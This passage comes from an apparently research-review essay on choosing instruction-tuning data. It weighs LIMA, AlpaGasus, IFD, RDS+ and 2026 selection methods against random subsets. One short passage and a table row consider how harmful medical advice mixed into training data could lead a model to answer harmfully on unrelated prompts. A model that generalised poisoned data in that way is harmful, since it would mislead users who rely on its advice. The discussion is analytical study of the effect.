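where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how quickly the worked steps approach the answer. For $\eta = 0.2$, the error is 1 when $r = 0.1$ and 361 when $r = 0.01$. Oddly, a smaller overlap does more harm, because the solution divides by the variance in the fine-tuning data. At $r = 0.2$ the error vanishes. In this model, then, the trouble comes from covering old skills in the wrong proportion, and mixing in enough suitable old material would cure it.

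The error first falls as $B$ grows, since the model is learning what pretraining missed. It then rises to a peak where $B$ equals $d$, and falls again towards a limit. Using an approximation for large $d$, Javanmard and colleagues prove that for small enough $r$ this limit is higher than the model's error before any fine-tuning, so the best number of prompts is less than $d$. Under a further condition, the first few prompts always help, so the best number is also greater than zero. A nonlinear GPT-2-type transformer with 9.5 million parameters also got better and then worse with more data on the same regression task.

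This theory can't be used to recommend a number of instructions, because it covers a linear learner trained to its minimum loss, and even the larger check involved no language. When a small subset beats the full pool, though, the theory offers another explanation, which is that the pool may have been too large or too narrow even if none of its examples were bad. The analysis also favours examples that are hard for the pretrained model, because they lie where pretraining left gaps. Selecting hard examples could therefore work without removing any bad ones.

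### Which experiments can test these predictions

| Experiment | Prediction it can test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing good answers with poor ones, for example 20% of them | Quality falls in a straight line when sampling at temperature 1, and much less at temperature 0 if the poor answers are scattered | A steep drop at a small bad share |
| Keeping the best-rated examples, or comparing them with random samples | If interference from size is the cause, a random subset of equal size gains as much as a selected one | The selected subset clearly beats the random one |
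| Varying the number of good examples | Scores rise and then fall if the data covers old skills poorly | Scores keep rising on old and new skills alike |
| Mixing in wrong or harmful advice on one topic | Damage stays on prompts like the bad ones | Misbehaviour on unrelated prompts |
| Flipping preference pairs | 10,000 pairs at 20% noise do about as well as 3,600 clean ones | The noisy set does as well as 10,000 clean pairs, or much worse than 3,600 |

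Few experiments match these conditions exactly. To test the first prediction, for instance, researchers must report the temperature and use poor answers that a judge can reliably recognise.

### What happens on new prompts

The largest gap in the theory is how it applies to prompts outside the training set, which are nearly all the prompts a model receives in practice. The mixture argument treats each prompt separately, but a typical instruction set contains each prompt once, with one answer, so the share of bad answers for any single prompt is either 0% or 100%. A mixture of 80% good and 20% bad arises only if the model treats many prompts as alike and does not distinguish those that had bad answers.

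How a model groups its training examples is an empirical matter. Suppose a training set contains dangerous medical advice alongside good answers on other subjects. A model could learn to give dangerous advice only about medicine, or it could learn something broader, such as giving harmful answers whenever someone asks for advice. Both fit the training data equally well. Abreu and colleagues treat unseen prompts as a separate case for this reason. To explain how a model combines its sources' knowledge on those prompts, their account also has to assume that the facts share a common structure and that the learner prefers simple solutions to memorising each case. The same preference could spread errors if a general habit of answering badly is simpler to represent than a list of topics on which to do so.

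## Experiments that keep only the best-rated examples

Researchers can test whether poor examples harm a model by rating every example in a pool, discarding those with low ratings and retraining. They have done this many times since 2023, mostly with Alpaca or similar pools, and the smaller set has often produced a better chat model than the full one. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from removing bad examples.

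### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

Interest in very small training sets grew with *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and lightly edited 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

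"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on all of Alpaca. But LIMA's examples don't come from Alpaca, so this last comparison can't show what happens when a developer keeps only part of one dataset.

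Zhou and colleagues tested quality and quantity separately with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the models' answers from 1 to 6, and the copy trained on filtered data scored about 0.5 points higher on average. The filters kept only answers with plenty of upvotes, but they also removed answers that were under 1,200 characters, written in the first person or referred to other answers. The higher score could therefore reflect better content, or just longer answers in an assistant's voice. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold did not improve the grades.

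A small set can also have gaps. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when people tried to have one. Adding 30 dialogues reduced failures to 1 of 46 turns and raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. The dialogues added only 3% to the data but improved the model's replies, which a 16-fold increase without new kinds of examples had not done.

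The hypothesis has held up less well for reasoning than for style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B either on LIMA's examples or on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The models trained on task-specific examples did far better on those tasks. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier work suggested. LIMA's result, though good evidence that a model can learn to chat from little data, is therefore weak evidence about how much data it needs for mathematics.

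### AlpaGasus

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests filtering more directly, because all its training sets came from the same pool. ChatGPT scored the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 examples (17.75%) that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models on this set and several others, then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to the 730 prompts in four test sets. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders.

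| Training examples | Selection | Result for the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Random draw from the 9,229 | Worse than the 9,229 on all four test sets |
| 6,000 | Random draw from the 9,229 | Worse than the 9,229, about equal to the full set |
| 9,229 | Score of 4.5 or more | Better than the full set on all four |
| 9,229 | Random draw from all of Alpaca | Worse than the selected 9,229 |
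| About 39,000 | Score of 4.0 or more | Better than the full set on two, no better on the other two |
| 52,002 | Everything | Reference |

Training on the selected set also gave better results with 13-billion-parameter models, and human judges agreed with GPT-4. Three people compared answers to 160 prompts, and by majority vote the model trained on the 9,229 selected examples had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses against the model trained on the full set. It won 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance, but on most prompts the smaller set brought no improvement.

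Chen and colleagues conclude that Alpaca's low-quality answers had been harming the model, but their results fit this explanation badly. ChatGPT gave scores in steps of 0.5, so about 13,000 examples scored below 4.0 and about 30,000 scored exactly 4.0. The lowest group contained real failures, such as a "no output" placeholder in reply to a request for a logo. Removing all 13,000, a quarter of the pool, left 39,000 examples and helped on only two of the four test sets. The clear gain came from also removing the 30,000 that scored 4.0. The paper prints two of these, one comparing commercial and investment banks and one on the uses of statistics in economics. ChatGPT rated both mostly accurate but marked them down for lacking detail and examples. I read this as evidence that the threshold of 4.5 mainly separated good answers from slightly better ones.

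Training length also complicates the comparison between the full and selected sets. The 7-billion-parameter models all trained for three epochs in batches of 128, which gives about 1,220 steps on the full set and 216 on the selected one, so the full set may have done worse partly because its model trained for too long. The comparison with 9,229 randomly chosen examples avoids this problem, since both models had the same number of examples and steps. It is the best evidence in the study that ChatGPT's scores were useful for choosing examples.

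Chen and colleagues also varied the filter and the dataset. A model trained on about 8,000 examples chosen by Claude 2 beat one trained on all of Alpaca on three of the four test sets. So did a model trained on 2,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated for helpfulness instead of accuracy. They also filtered a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. Training on the best-rated quarter gave better results than training on the full set on two test sets, and about the same results on the other two. This is consistent with the idea that filtering should help less when the answers are better to begin with.

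### Where the full set did better

The same models took four conventional benchmarks: BBH (hard reasoning), DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (knowledge). Higher scores are better.

| Model size | Training set | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Random 9,229 | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B | Selected 9,229 | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
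| 7B | Full set | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | **40.86** |
| 13B | Random 9,229 | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| 13B | Selected 9,229 | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B | Full set | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | **47.89** |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the selected data beat the full set on three of four benchmarks, but each margin was under one point. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the difference was less than one problem. The full set led on MMLU by about two points, which at 7B means nearly 300 more correct answers out of some 14,000. That is the largest and most reliable difference between the two sets. Selection recovered about half of what the 7B model lost when it trained on a random 9,229 examples instead of all 52,002. Recovering the other half may have required wider coverage or just more training steps.

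The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 88% of the examples that mentioned common programming languages (leaving 85 of 718), compared with 82% of the whole pool. On a test set divided into 29 skills, the 7B model trained on the selected data did at least as well as the full-data model on 22. It had no advantage on the other seven, which included coding.

On Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, models trained on a filtered 3,000 beat those trained on the full set, with GPT-4 as judge. But models trained on a random 3,000 also beat the full-set models on several benchmarks. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 31.61 on DROP when trained on the random sample and 26.94 when trained on the full set. In that case, a good part of the improvement came from training on less data, whatever its quality.

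### Small sets chosen without a quality score

Some well-known results that seem to support quality filtering come from studies that didn't rate quality. In *Maybe Only 0.5% Data is Needed*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind AlpaGasus, trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Galactica model on a large collection of language tasks. They tested it only on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another.

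| Training data | Share of the pool | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.19% |
| All tasks | 100% | 54.06% |
| Natural language inference only | 5% | **62.95%** |
| A spread-out sample of those examples | 0.5% | 56.64% |
| Those most similar to a typical example | 0.5% | 31.70% |
| Those least similar to a typical example | 0.5% | 32.12% |

The 0.5% sample, about 16,000 examples, beat the full pool because the researchers had first removed the data for every other task. Cutting the remaining data by nine tenths lowered accuracy by more than six points. The sampling method also mattered, because two other samples of the same size left the model worse than no training. The researchers suspect that these samples came mostly from one or two of the five underlying datasets. The 0.5% figure is of little use to a developer of a general assistant, who can't discard all tasks but one.

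Choosing examples by answer length alone has outperformed choosing them by quality score. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on all of Alpaca and to one trained on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had scored highest. Against a model trained on LIMA's hand-picked set, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. GPT-3.5 had scored most of the 1,000 long answers at only 3.5, so both AlpaGasus's filter and the looser threshold of 4.0 would have excluded them.

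Zhao and colleagues tested in several ways whether GPT-4 simply favoured long answers. They stopped the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and in another test used prompts to make both models' answers similar in length. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the model trained on long answers. People told to ignore length chose it over the full-data model in 71.0% of 425 judgements. Length also can't be the whole explanation because LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as those used to train the long-answer model.

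The result was weaker with other models. Llama-2-13B scored 5.40 on MT-Bench after training on the full dataset, 5.32 after training on the 1,000 longest examples and 4.70 after training on the 1,000 top-scored examples. Mistral-7B did best with the top-scored examples, at 6.06, followed by the longest at 5.80 and the full dataset at 5.35. A developer who tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

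### Newer methods and the 15% result

Recent methods estimate how useful an example is to the model, instead of asking another model how good it looks. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, put a candidate example into the prompt ahead of a test task and measure whether it makes the correct answer less surprising. Their measure of surprise is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For a candidate $T$ and test tasks $S_1$ to $S_n$, the score is essentially

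$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(S_i\mid T_{\text{rand}})-\mathrm{PPL}(S_i\mid T)}{\mathrm{PPL}(S_i)}$$

where $T_{\text{rand}}$ is meaningless text of the same length as $T$. The comparison is needed because any long text before a task tends to lower perplexity. If an answer has a perplexity of 8 on its own, 7.5 after random text and 6.5 after the candidate, the candidate scores 0.125 on that task. The researchers average over 1,020 tasks, then train a classifier on a few thousand scored examples so that they don't have to repeat the calculation for the whole pool.

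They trained three models on different shares of Alpaca and averaged the results of 12 benchmarks:

| Model | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 42.91 | 42.09 | 42.08 | **43.37** | 37.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.53 | 46.80 | 47.72 | **47.89** | 46.65 |
| LLaMA2-7B | **39.19** | 38.55 | 38.84 | 38.45 | 38.54 |

LLaMA3.1-8B scored 5.42 points higher when trained on a selected 15% of the data than on the full set. A random 15% scored 40.52, so nearly half of the gain required no selection. Examples chosen by AlpaGasus's method scored 40.42, no better than random, although they did better than random examples when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with RICO's. Yang and colleagues chose 15% as their main setting after seeing that it gave the best scores on these benchmarks, then compared all the methods at that share. This probably makes their own method look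 somewhat better than it is.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, use a similar idea but test each candidate on varied, difficult examples related to it from the pool. They give more weight to improvements on less similar examples and skip candidates that closely resemble ones already chosen. Most of their experiments keep 10% of the data. When they fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on between 5% and 20% of the Alpaca version with GPT-4's answers, performance again peaked at 15% and then declined slightly.

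I wouldn't treat 15% as a general rule. Yang and colleagues found the best share to be 1% for LLaMA2-7B, and 5% when they switched from Alpaca to another pool, WizardLM. They also kept the number of epochs at three, so a larger share meant longer training. The peak at 15% of Alpaca came at about 180 training steps, and we can't tell from their experiment whether it depends on the amount of data or the length of training.

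Training on the full set still gave better results for some abilities. Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.34 on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, after training on everything, and 23.07 after training on the selected 15%. In Han and Huang's experiments, Llama3.1-8B scored 55.42 in school mathematics with the full WizardLM data and 52.84 with their selected 10%. They also trained it on medical data, and on the medical questions in MMLU it scored 71.33 with all the data, 65.33 with a selected 30% and 45.67 with a random 30%. Selection was clearly worthwhile if only 30% of the medical data could be used, but it did not make up for leaving out the rest.

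The effect on general knowledge seems to depend on the age of the base model. With the original LLaMA and LLaMA2-7B, training on all of Alpaca gave better MMLU scores than training on a selected subset. LLaMA2-7B scored 43.69 with the full set and 36.39 with RICO's 15%. With LLaMA3.1-8B the full set was much worse, at 43.26 against 52.30. Alpaca's answers come from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and long training on them may now damage more knowledge than it adds. Han and Huang's results fit this explanation. They used GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, and Llama3.1-8B scored less than two points lower on MMLU with the full set than with their selected 10%. The two teams' set-ups differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, a 2023 finding about how much of Alpaca to keep can be wrong for a newer model even if the original experiment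 was sound.

### What a filter changes besides quality

A filter that raises the average quality score also changes the length, subject and difficulty of the examples, and any of these changes could explain a better model. Necula and colleagues split their data into three bins on each of four measures, and checked whether the success of one measure was due to another. In the dataset where similarity between prompt and answer had looked useful, nearly half of the examples with the highest ratio of answer length to prompt length were in the top similarity bin. In FLAN, the other dataset, nearly half were in the middle similarity bin, which had worked best. When the researchers removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity hardly affected the results for length ratio.

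The length ratio partly measures the kind of task. In FLAN, a high-ratio example might ask for a positive restaurant review and give a full review as the answer. A low-ratio example might supply the review, ask whether it is positive or negative, and give a one-word answer. Both answers can be correct. Keeping the high-ratio examples selects more writing tasks and fewer classification tasks, which should produce a model that writes better.

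Necula and colleagues also relied mainly on perplexity on held-out answers, which can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that as LIMA's training continued, perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while ChatGPT's grades for the model's own answers got better, so they chose the final version of the model by hand.

Difficulty is just as hard to separate from quality. Han and Huang ranked the examples in the GPT-4 version of Alpaca by how difficult each was for the model, and again by how much each helped with related examples. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 10.1% of their examples, about what two random tenths would share. Yet models trained on subsets chosen by difficulty and by a refined version of the second measure beat the model trained on the full set by almost the same margin. They scored 1.198 and 1.215, where 1 means an even contest and 2 means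 winning every comparison. If two largely different subsets do equally well, neither is likely to contain the only good examples in the pool. More likely, the pool is repetitive enough that many subsets would work, or the full set loses because the model trains on it for longer.

Judges' preferences are another problem. AlpaGasus used one OpenAI model to choose the data and another to judge the result. If both rate detailed, tidy answers highly, the model trained on the chosen data could have won without giving more useful answers. The human study makes it unlikely that this explains the whole win, but people can have the same preference. In Han and Huang's experiment, Llama3.1-8B had nearly the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval whether it was fine-tuned on their 10% subset of WizardLM (6.11%) or on the full set (6.02%). After adjustment for length, the full set was ahead, 14.75% to 13.13%.

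Researchers can isolate the effect of answer quality by keeping the prompts and changing only the answers. Zhao and colleagues did this by having GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite each answer in their 1,000 longest examples. Llama-2-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter. Llama-2-13B's MT-Bench score rose from 5.32 to 6.09, compared with 5.40 after training on the full Alpaca set. Because the subjects were the same and length can't explain the gain, this is stronger evidence than any of the filtering results that better answers make a better model. However, the rewriting changed style and level of detail as well as accuracy, and GPT-4 was again the judge.

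## Experiments that compare selected data with random samples

A random sample of the same size shows how much of a selected subset's advantage comes from the selection and how much from training on less data. In AlpaGasus, a model trained on 9,229 selected examples outperformed one trained on 9,229 random examples, but the pool held only 52,002. Developers now choose from pools of millions, where many selection methods have done no better than random sampling and a few have still outperformed it.

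### Two scoring rules

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much a question helps the model to predict its answer. For a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{s(A\mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

where $s(A\mid Q)$ is the average loss per answer token when the model has read the question, and $s(A)$ is the average loss on the same answer without it. If the loss is 2.0 without the question and 1.2 with it, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means that the question hardly helped, which the method treats as a sign of a difficult and therefore useful example.

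The developer first sorts the pool's instructions into 100 clusters by meaning, then trains the base model for one epoch on ten examples from each cluster, which gives it a basic ability to follow instructions. The trained model then scores every example in the pool, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones. One weakness is that an answer paired with the wrong question should also score near 1, because the question doesn't help the model predict it. Another is that IFD can favor short questions. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied IFD to a large pool, and the selected instructions averaged only 42 tokens.

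RDS+ doesn't try to measure quality. It looks for examples that resemble a small set of target examples, such as sample questions from the tests that the developer cares about. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compute it as follows:

1. A language model reads an example, question and answer together. Its last layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token.
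2. A weighted average combines the hidden states into one vector. In an example of $L$ tokens, token $i$ has weight $i/(1+2+\dots+L)$, so three tokens have weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens count for more because the model has read more of the text by then.
3. The same steps produce a vector for each target example, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity.
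4. The target examples take turns. Each one adds the most similar example still available, until the subset is large enough.

When there are several target tasks, the method instead picks the highest-scoring example for each task in turn, where an example's score is its similarity to the closest target example from that task. When Ivison and colleagues ranked examples by their average similarity to all tasks, the final model scored 47.9 rather than 50.9. Similarities to school mathematics problems were higher than similarities to chat prompts, so averaging probably filled the subset with mathematics.

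### Random draws from OpenHermes and WildChat

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples, most of them machine-written, from 16 sources. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers used about 440,000 English ones. They selected 10,000 examples with each method, drew five random sets of 10,000, and fine-tuned two base models on each set. The scores below are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction-following.

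| Model and pool | No fine-tuning | Random, average (range) | IFD | Best of the six | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 52.90 | 58.11 (57.04–59.26) | 55.13 | 59.58 | 59.73 |
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 43.24 | 53.00 (51.64–54.01) | 48.69 | 53.45 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 52.90 | 59.16 (58.52–59.55) | 57.43 | 60.50 | 61.65 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 43.24 | 53.35 (52.79–54.35) | 53.08 | 54.59 | 54.58 |

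The IFD selector did worse than the average random draw every time, and on OpenHermes it did worse than the worst random draw. The best selector beat the random average by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but this overstates the benefit of selection, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which of the six to use. Xia and colleagues conclude that random selection is the better choice for large pools once the resources each approach requires are considered. One selector, ZIP, took about a week to choose 50,000 examples. The researchers abandoned another method that would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 graphics processors.

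Their evidence that selection has no benefit at all is weaker. They ran a significance test for each selector and got no p-value below 0.30, but the test compared scores across benchmarks on which results ranged from about 30 to over 80. A real gain of one or two points would be hard to detect with that much variation. They also had to simplify some methods to run them at this scale. For LESS, which is meant to find data for a particular task, they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target.

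In one of their own experiments, selection also beat random sampling for Llama3-8B. They grouped each pool into clusters and chose examples from each cluster by length. Llama3-8B scored 56.23 when fine-tuned on the examples chosen from OpenHermes and 55.51 on those from WildChat. These scores were about three points and two points above the averages for random samples, and higher than any single random sample's score. With Qwen2-7B, the same method did no better than random sampling on OpenHermes and slightly worse on WildChat.

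### Choosing 10,000 from 200,000 or 5.8 million

Ivison and colleagues varied the size of the pool but always selected 10,000 examples. The large pool contained 5.8 million examples from the datasets behind Tulu 2, an open chat model, as they were before its developers cut them down. The small pool was a sample of 200,000 examples from the large one. For each of seven tests, they made a selection, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on it and ran that test. The scores for random selection are averages of three runs, while the others come from single runs.

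| Selection of 10,000 examples | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

With the larger pool, IFD fell further behind random selection, while RDS+ moved further ahead of it. This is probably because a larger pool allows more extreme choices. Selecting 10,000 examples keeps the top 5% of a pool of 200,000, but only the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. If a score is only loosely related to usefulness, the highest-scoring examples may just be odd ones. A method based on similarity, such as RDS+, can find closer matches in a larger pool.

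The averages don't show how much results differed between tests. IFD picked many conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT transcripts, and with the small pool it had the best score of any method on AlpacaEval (45.9%, against 33.2% for balanced random). A developer who tested only with an LLM judge, as AlpacaEval does, would have thought IFD worked well. But it scored only 57.9 on SQuAD, a reading test, where balanced random data scored 80.6. SQuAD grades short answers by their wording, so a model that has learned to give long, chatty answers loses marks even when it is right.

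About two thirds of RDS+'s lead over balanced random selection from the large pool came from school mathematics (33.9 against 16.5) and AlpacaEval (53.5% against 29.0%). On MMLU, the knowledge test, it led by about two points. The make-up of the pool helps to explain this pattern, because two collections, Open Orca and FLAN, supply 94% of the examples and a random draw contains little else. RDS+ selected more worked reasoning for the mathematics test and more code for the programming test. Much of its success therefore probably came from correcting the mix of data, and this result doesn't imply that the rejected examples were bad.

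Ivison and colleagues also selected single sets of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. RDS+ scored 50.9 and ordinary random selection 44.5. Balanced random selection, which draws equally from each source, scored 47.5, so it achieved nearly half of RDS+'s gain over ordinary random selection. The mix that Tulu 2's developers had assembled by hand scored 49.5. Training on all 5.8 million examples scored within 0.1 points of RDS+, which used about 6% of them.

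### The cost of scoring a large pool

A selector also has to read the whole pool, and Ivison and colleagues estimate what this costs. For a model with $N$ parameters, training takes about $6N$ operations per token and scoring about $2N$. If the pool has $P$ examples, the developer keeps $D$ of them, and each is up to 2,048 tokens long, their estimate for RDS+ with two epochs of training is

$$\underbrace{2\cdot 2048\cdot 2N\cdot P}_{\text{scoring the pool}}+\underbrace{2\cdot 2048\cdot 6N\cdot D}_{\text{training}}$$

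Scoring the pool therefore takes as much compute as training on $P/3$ examples. A developer who uses RDS+ to find the best 10,000 examples in a pool of 5.8 million could have trained on about 1.9 million random examples with the same compute. When timed, scoring a pool of 4.8 million took 87 hours on one graphics processor, while training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour.

Selection takes the same amount of computation whether the developer keeps 10,000 examples or a million, so it makes more sense for large training sets. At equal computation, RDS+ began to beat balanced random selection at roughly 326,000 examples. A developer can also reduce the computation by reusing the vectors or scoring with a smaller model. In a test with eight different models to train, a 1.5-billion-parameter selector led to an average score of 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

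### Results from 2026

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found no clear benefit from data selection when they fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They scored each training example by the structure of its reasoning, with credit for signs of checking and backtracking, and predicted in advance that the top quarter would beat a random quarter by more than two points. The model scored 69.5 after training on the top 15,607 examples, 69.0 after a random 15,607, and 69.5 after all 62,562.

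In the same project, differences this small could come from the random seed alone. When the researchers trained one configuration three times with different seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate that detecting a true difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs of each version. Their selection experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but it could have missed a benefit of several points.

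Four other studies from 2026 report gains, each for a new method:

- Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, fine-tune a model briefly on a random tenth of the pool and compare it with the original. They discard examples whose loss changed unusually much or little, then keep those with the lowest value of the original model's uncertainty minus the tuned model's.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, have the model answer each instruction five times at a high temperature. They prefer instructions whose answers differ widely and in several ways, and they choose some from each of 1,000 clusters.
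- CRDS, from Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, resembles RDS+. Its more successful version first rescales the vectors, a step called whitening, so that a few dominant directions don't decide which examples count as similar.
- Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, combine a quality score with coverage of many concepts. Each further example of a concept adds less to the total, and limits on length stop the quality score from favouring short examples.

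The table sets some of their results beside the Greek experiment. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Selection method and test | Pool | Kept | Random | Selected | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning structure, Greek | 62,562 | 15,607 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| InstructDiff, mathematics | 10,000 | 1,000 | 25.80 | 31.63 | 27.05 |
| InstructDiff, mathematics | 100,000 | 10,000 | 27.94 | 29.80 | 27.16 |
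| Answer divergence, Llama 3 8B on written-out reasoning | 100,000 | 10,000 | 38.65 | 45.11 | 40.22 |
| Answer divergence, Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 52,000 | 10,000 | 66.76 | 69.06 | 64.02 |
| CRDS with whitening | 2 million | 70,000 | 82.58 | 83.96 | 83.25 |

Cui and colleagues chose 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in the Tulu 3 training set. They report that Qwen3 models of three sizes did better when fine-tuned on this subset than on a random 50,000 or on the full set. They also report that their method's advantage over other selection methods was larger on subjective tests than on objective ones.

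InstructDiff's lead over random selection shrank as the pool grew, from 5.8 points with 10,000 mathematics problems to 1.9 with 100,000, and from 3.7 points to 0.8 on general instructions. This contradicts Su and colleagues' description of the gains as growing with scale. The 1,000 mathematics problems chosen from the small pool also produced a better model than the 10,000 chosen from the large one, which is odd if the method reliably finds the most useful data.

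### Why the results disagree

Pool size explains some of the conflict. Li and colleagues used pools of 52,000 to 100,000 examples, and even IFD beat random selection in five of their six comparisons. IFD did worse on average than random selection in all the large-pool comparisons by Xia and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues. But Ivison and colleagues also found that it did worse with 200,000 examples, so pool size can't explain all of the conflict.

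How noisy the pool is should matter too, because removing bad examples can't help much if there are few of them. The researchers in the Greek project had already discarded generated reasoning that reached a wrong answer, which may be why a further filter did so little. Other evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues describe the pool of written-out reasoning as noisier. With Llama 3 8B, answer divergence had its largest gain over the full data on that pool (4.9 points), but with Qwen2.5-7B it had its smallest gain there (3.3 points). Xia and colleagues consider WildChat the noisier of their two pools, but their selectors gained little there.

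Several selectors lose to random selection because they choose examples that are too similar. Xia and colleagues tested this by picking the top-scoring examples within each cluster of OpenHermes instead of across the whole pool. With a selector that prefers high-loss examples, this raised Llama3-8B's score from 47.59 to 52.52 and Qwen2-7B's from 54.02 to 57.24. With IFD, one model improved and the other got slightly worse. Xia and colleagues infer that diversity matters more than quality, but even with clustering, none of the four quality-based selectors reached the random average on either model. The result supports the narrower claim that diversity, which a random sample has without any extra work, recovered part of the performance lost by selecting on scores.

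Target examples give RDS+ and CRDS an advantage that a general quality filter lacks. In most of their experiments, Ivison and colleagues chose training data using sample questions from the benchmarks they tested the model on. When they used questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, instead, the RDS+ score on the Tulu 2 data fell only from 50.9 to 50.4. On the Tulu 3 data it fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the score of about 74.7 for random selection, mainly because of a large drop on reading and multilingual questions. A developer who can't predict what users will ask for should therefore expect less from this kind of selection. CRDS may depend on its targets even more, because Shu and colleagues describe matching training data to the test questions themselves.

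Selecting data with target examples doesn't always beat random selection. On the pool Shu and colleagues used, RDS+ scored 82.60 and random selection 82.58. That pool was already a balanced mix of reasoning, general and industrial tasks, so RDS+ had less imbalance to correct than in a pool dominated by two collections. Choosing the longest answers, which had worked well on Alpaca, lowered the score to 74.24.

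The number of training runs also limits some of these comparisons. In the study by Xia and colleagues, models trained on different random sets of 10,000 OpenHermes examples differed by more than two points, so a one-point lead for one selected set over one random set is weak evidence that selection helped. The gains for answer divergence and CRDS are more credible because they are averages over five runs. Su and colleagues don't report repeated runs for InstructDiff.

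Finally, all four positive studies from 2026 introduced a new method, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Li and colleagues' answer divergence method had an average score of 50.85 with 1,000 clusters, but about 46, the same as random selection, with 500 or 2,000. Each half of their formula did worse than random when used alone. An advantage that depends this much on the settings may not carry over to a new pool. Shu and colleagues ran CRDS with two settings and reported the better one. RDS+ had a clear lead when its developers tested it but none when Shu and colleagues used it as a baseline, although the different pool may be the reason.

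These experiments support choosing data to match known tasks, especially when the pool is badly unbalanced. They give much less support to using a general score to pick out good examples from a large pool. The modest gains of CRDS and H-MSAE are the best evidence that some selection still helps at that scale, and they are worth replicating.

### What random subsets show about redundancy

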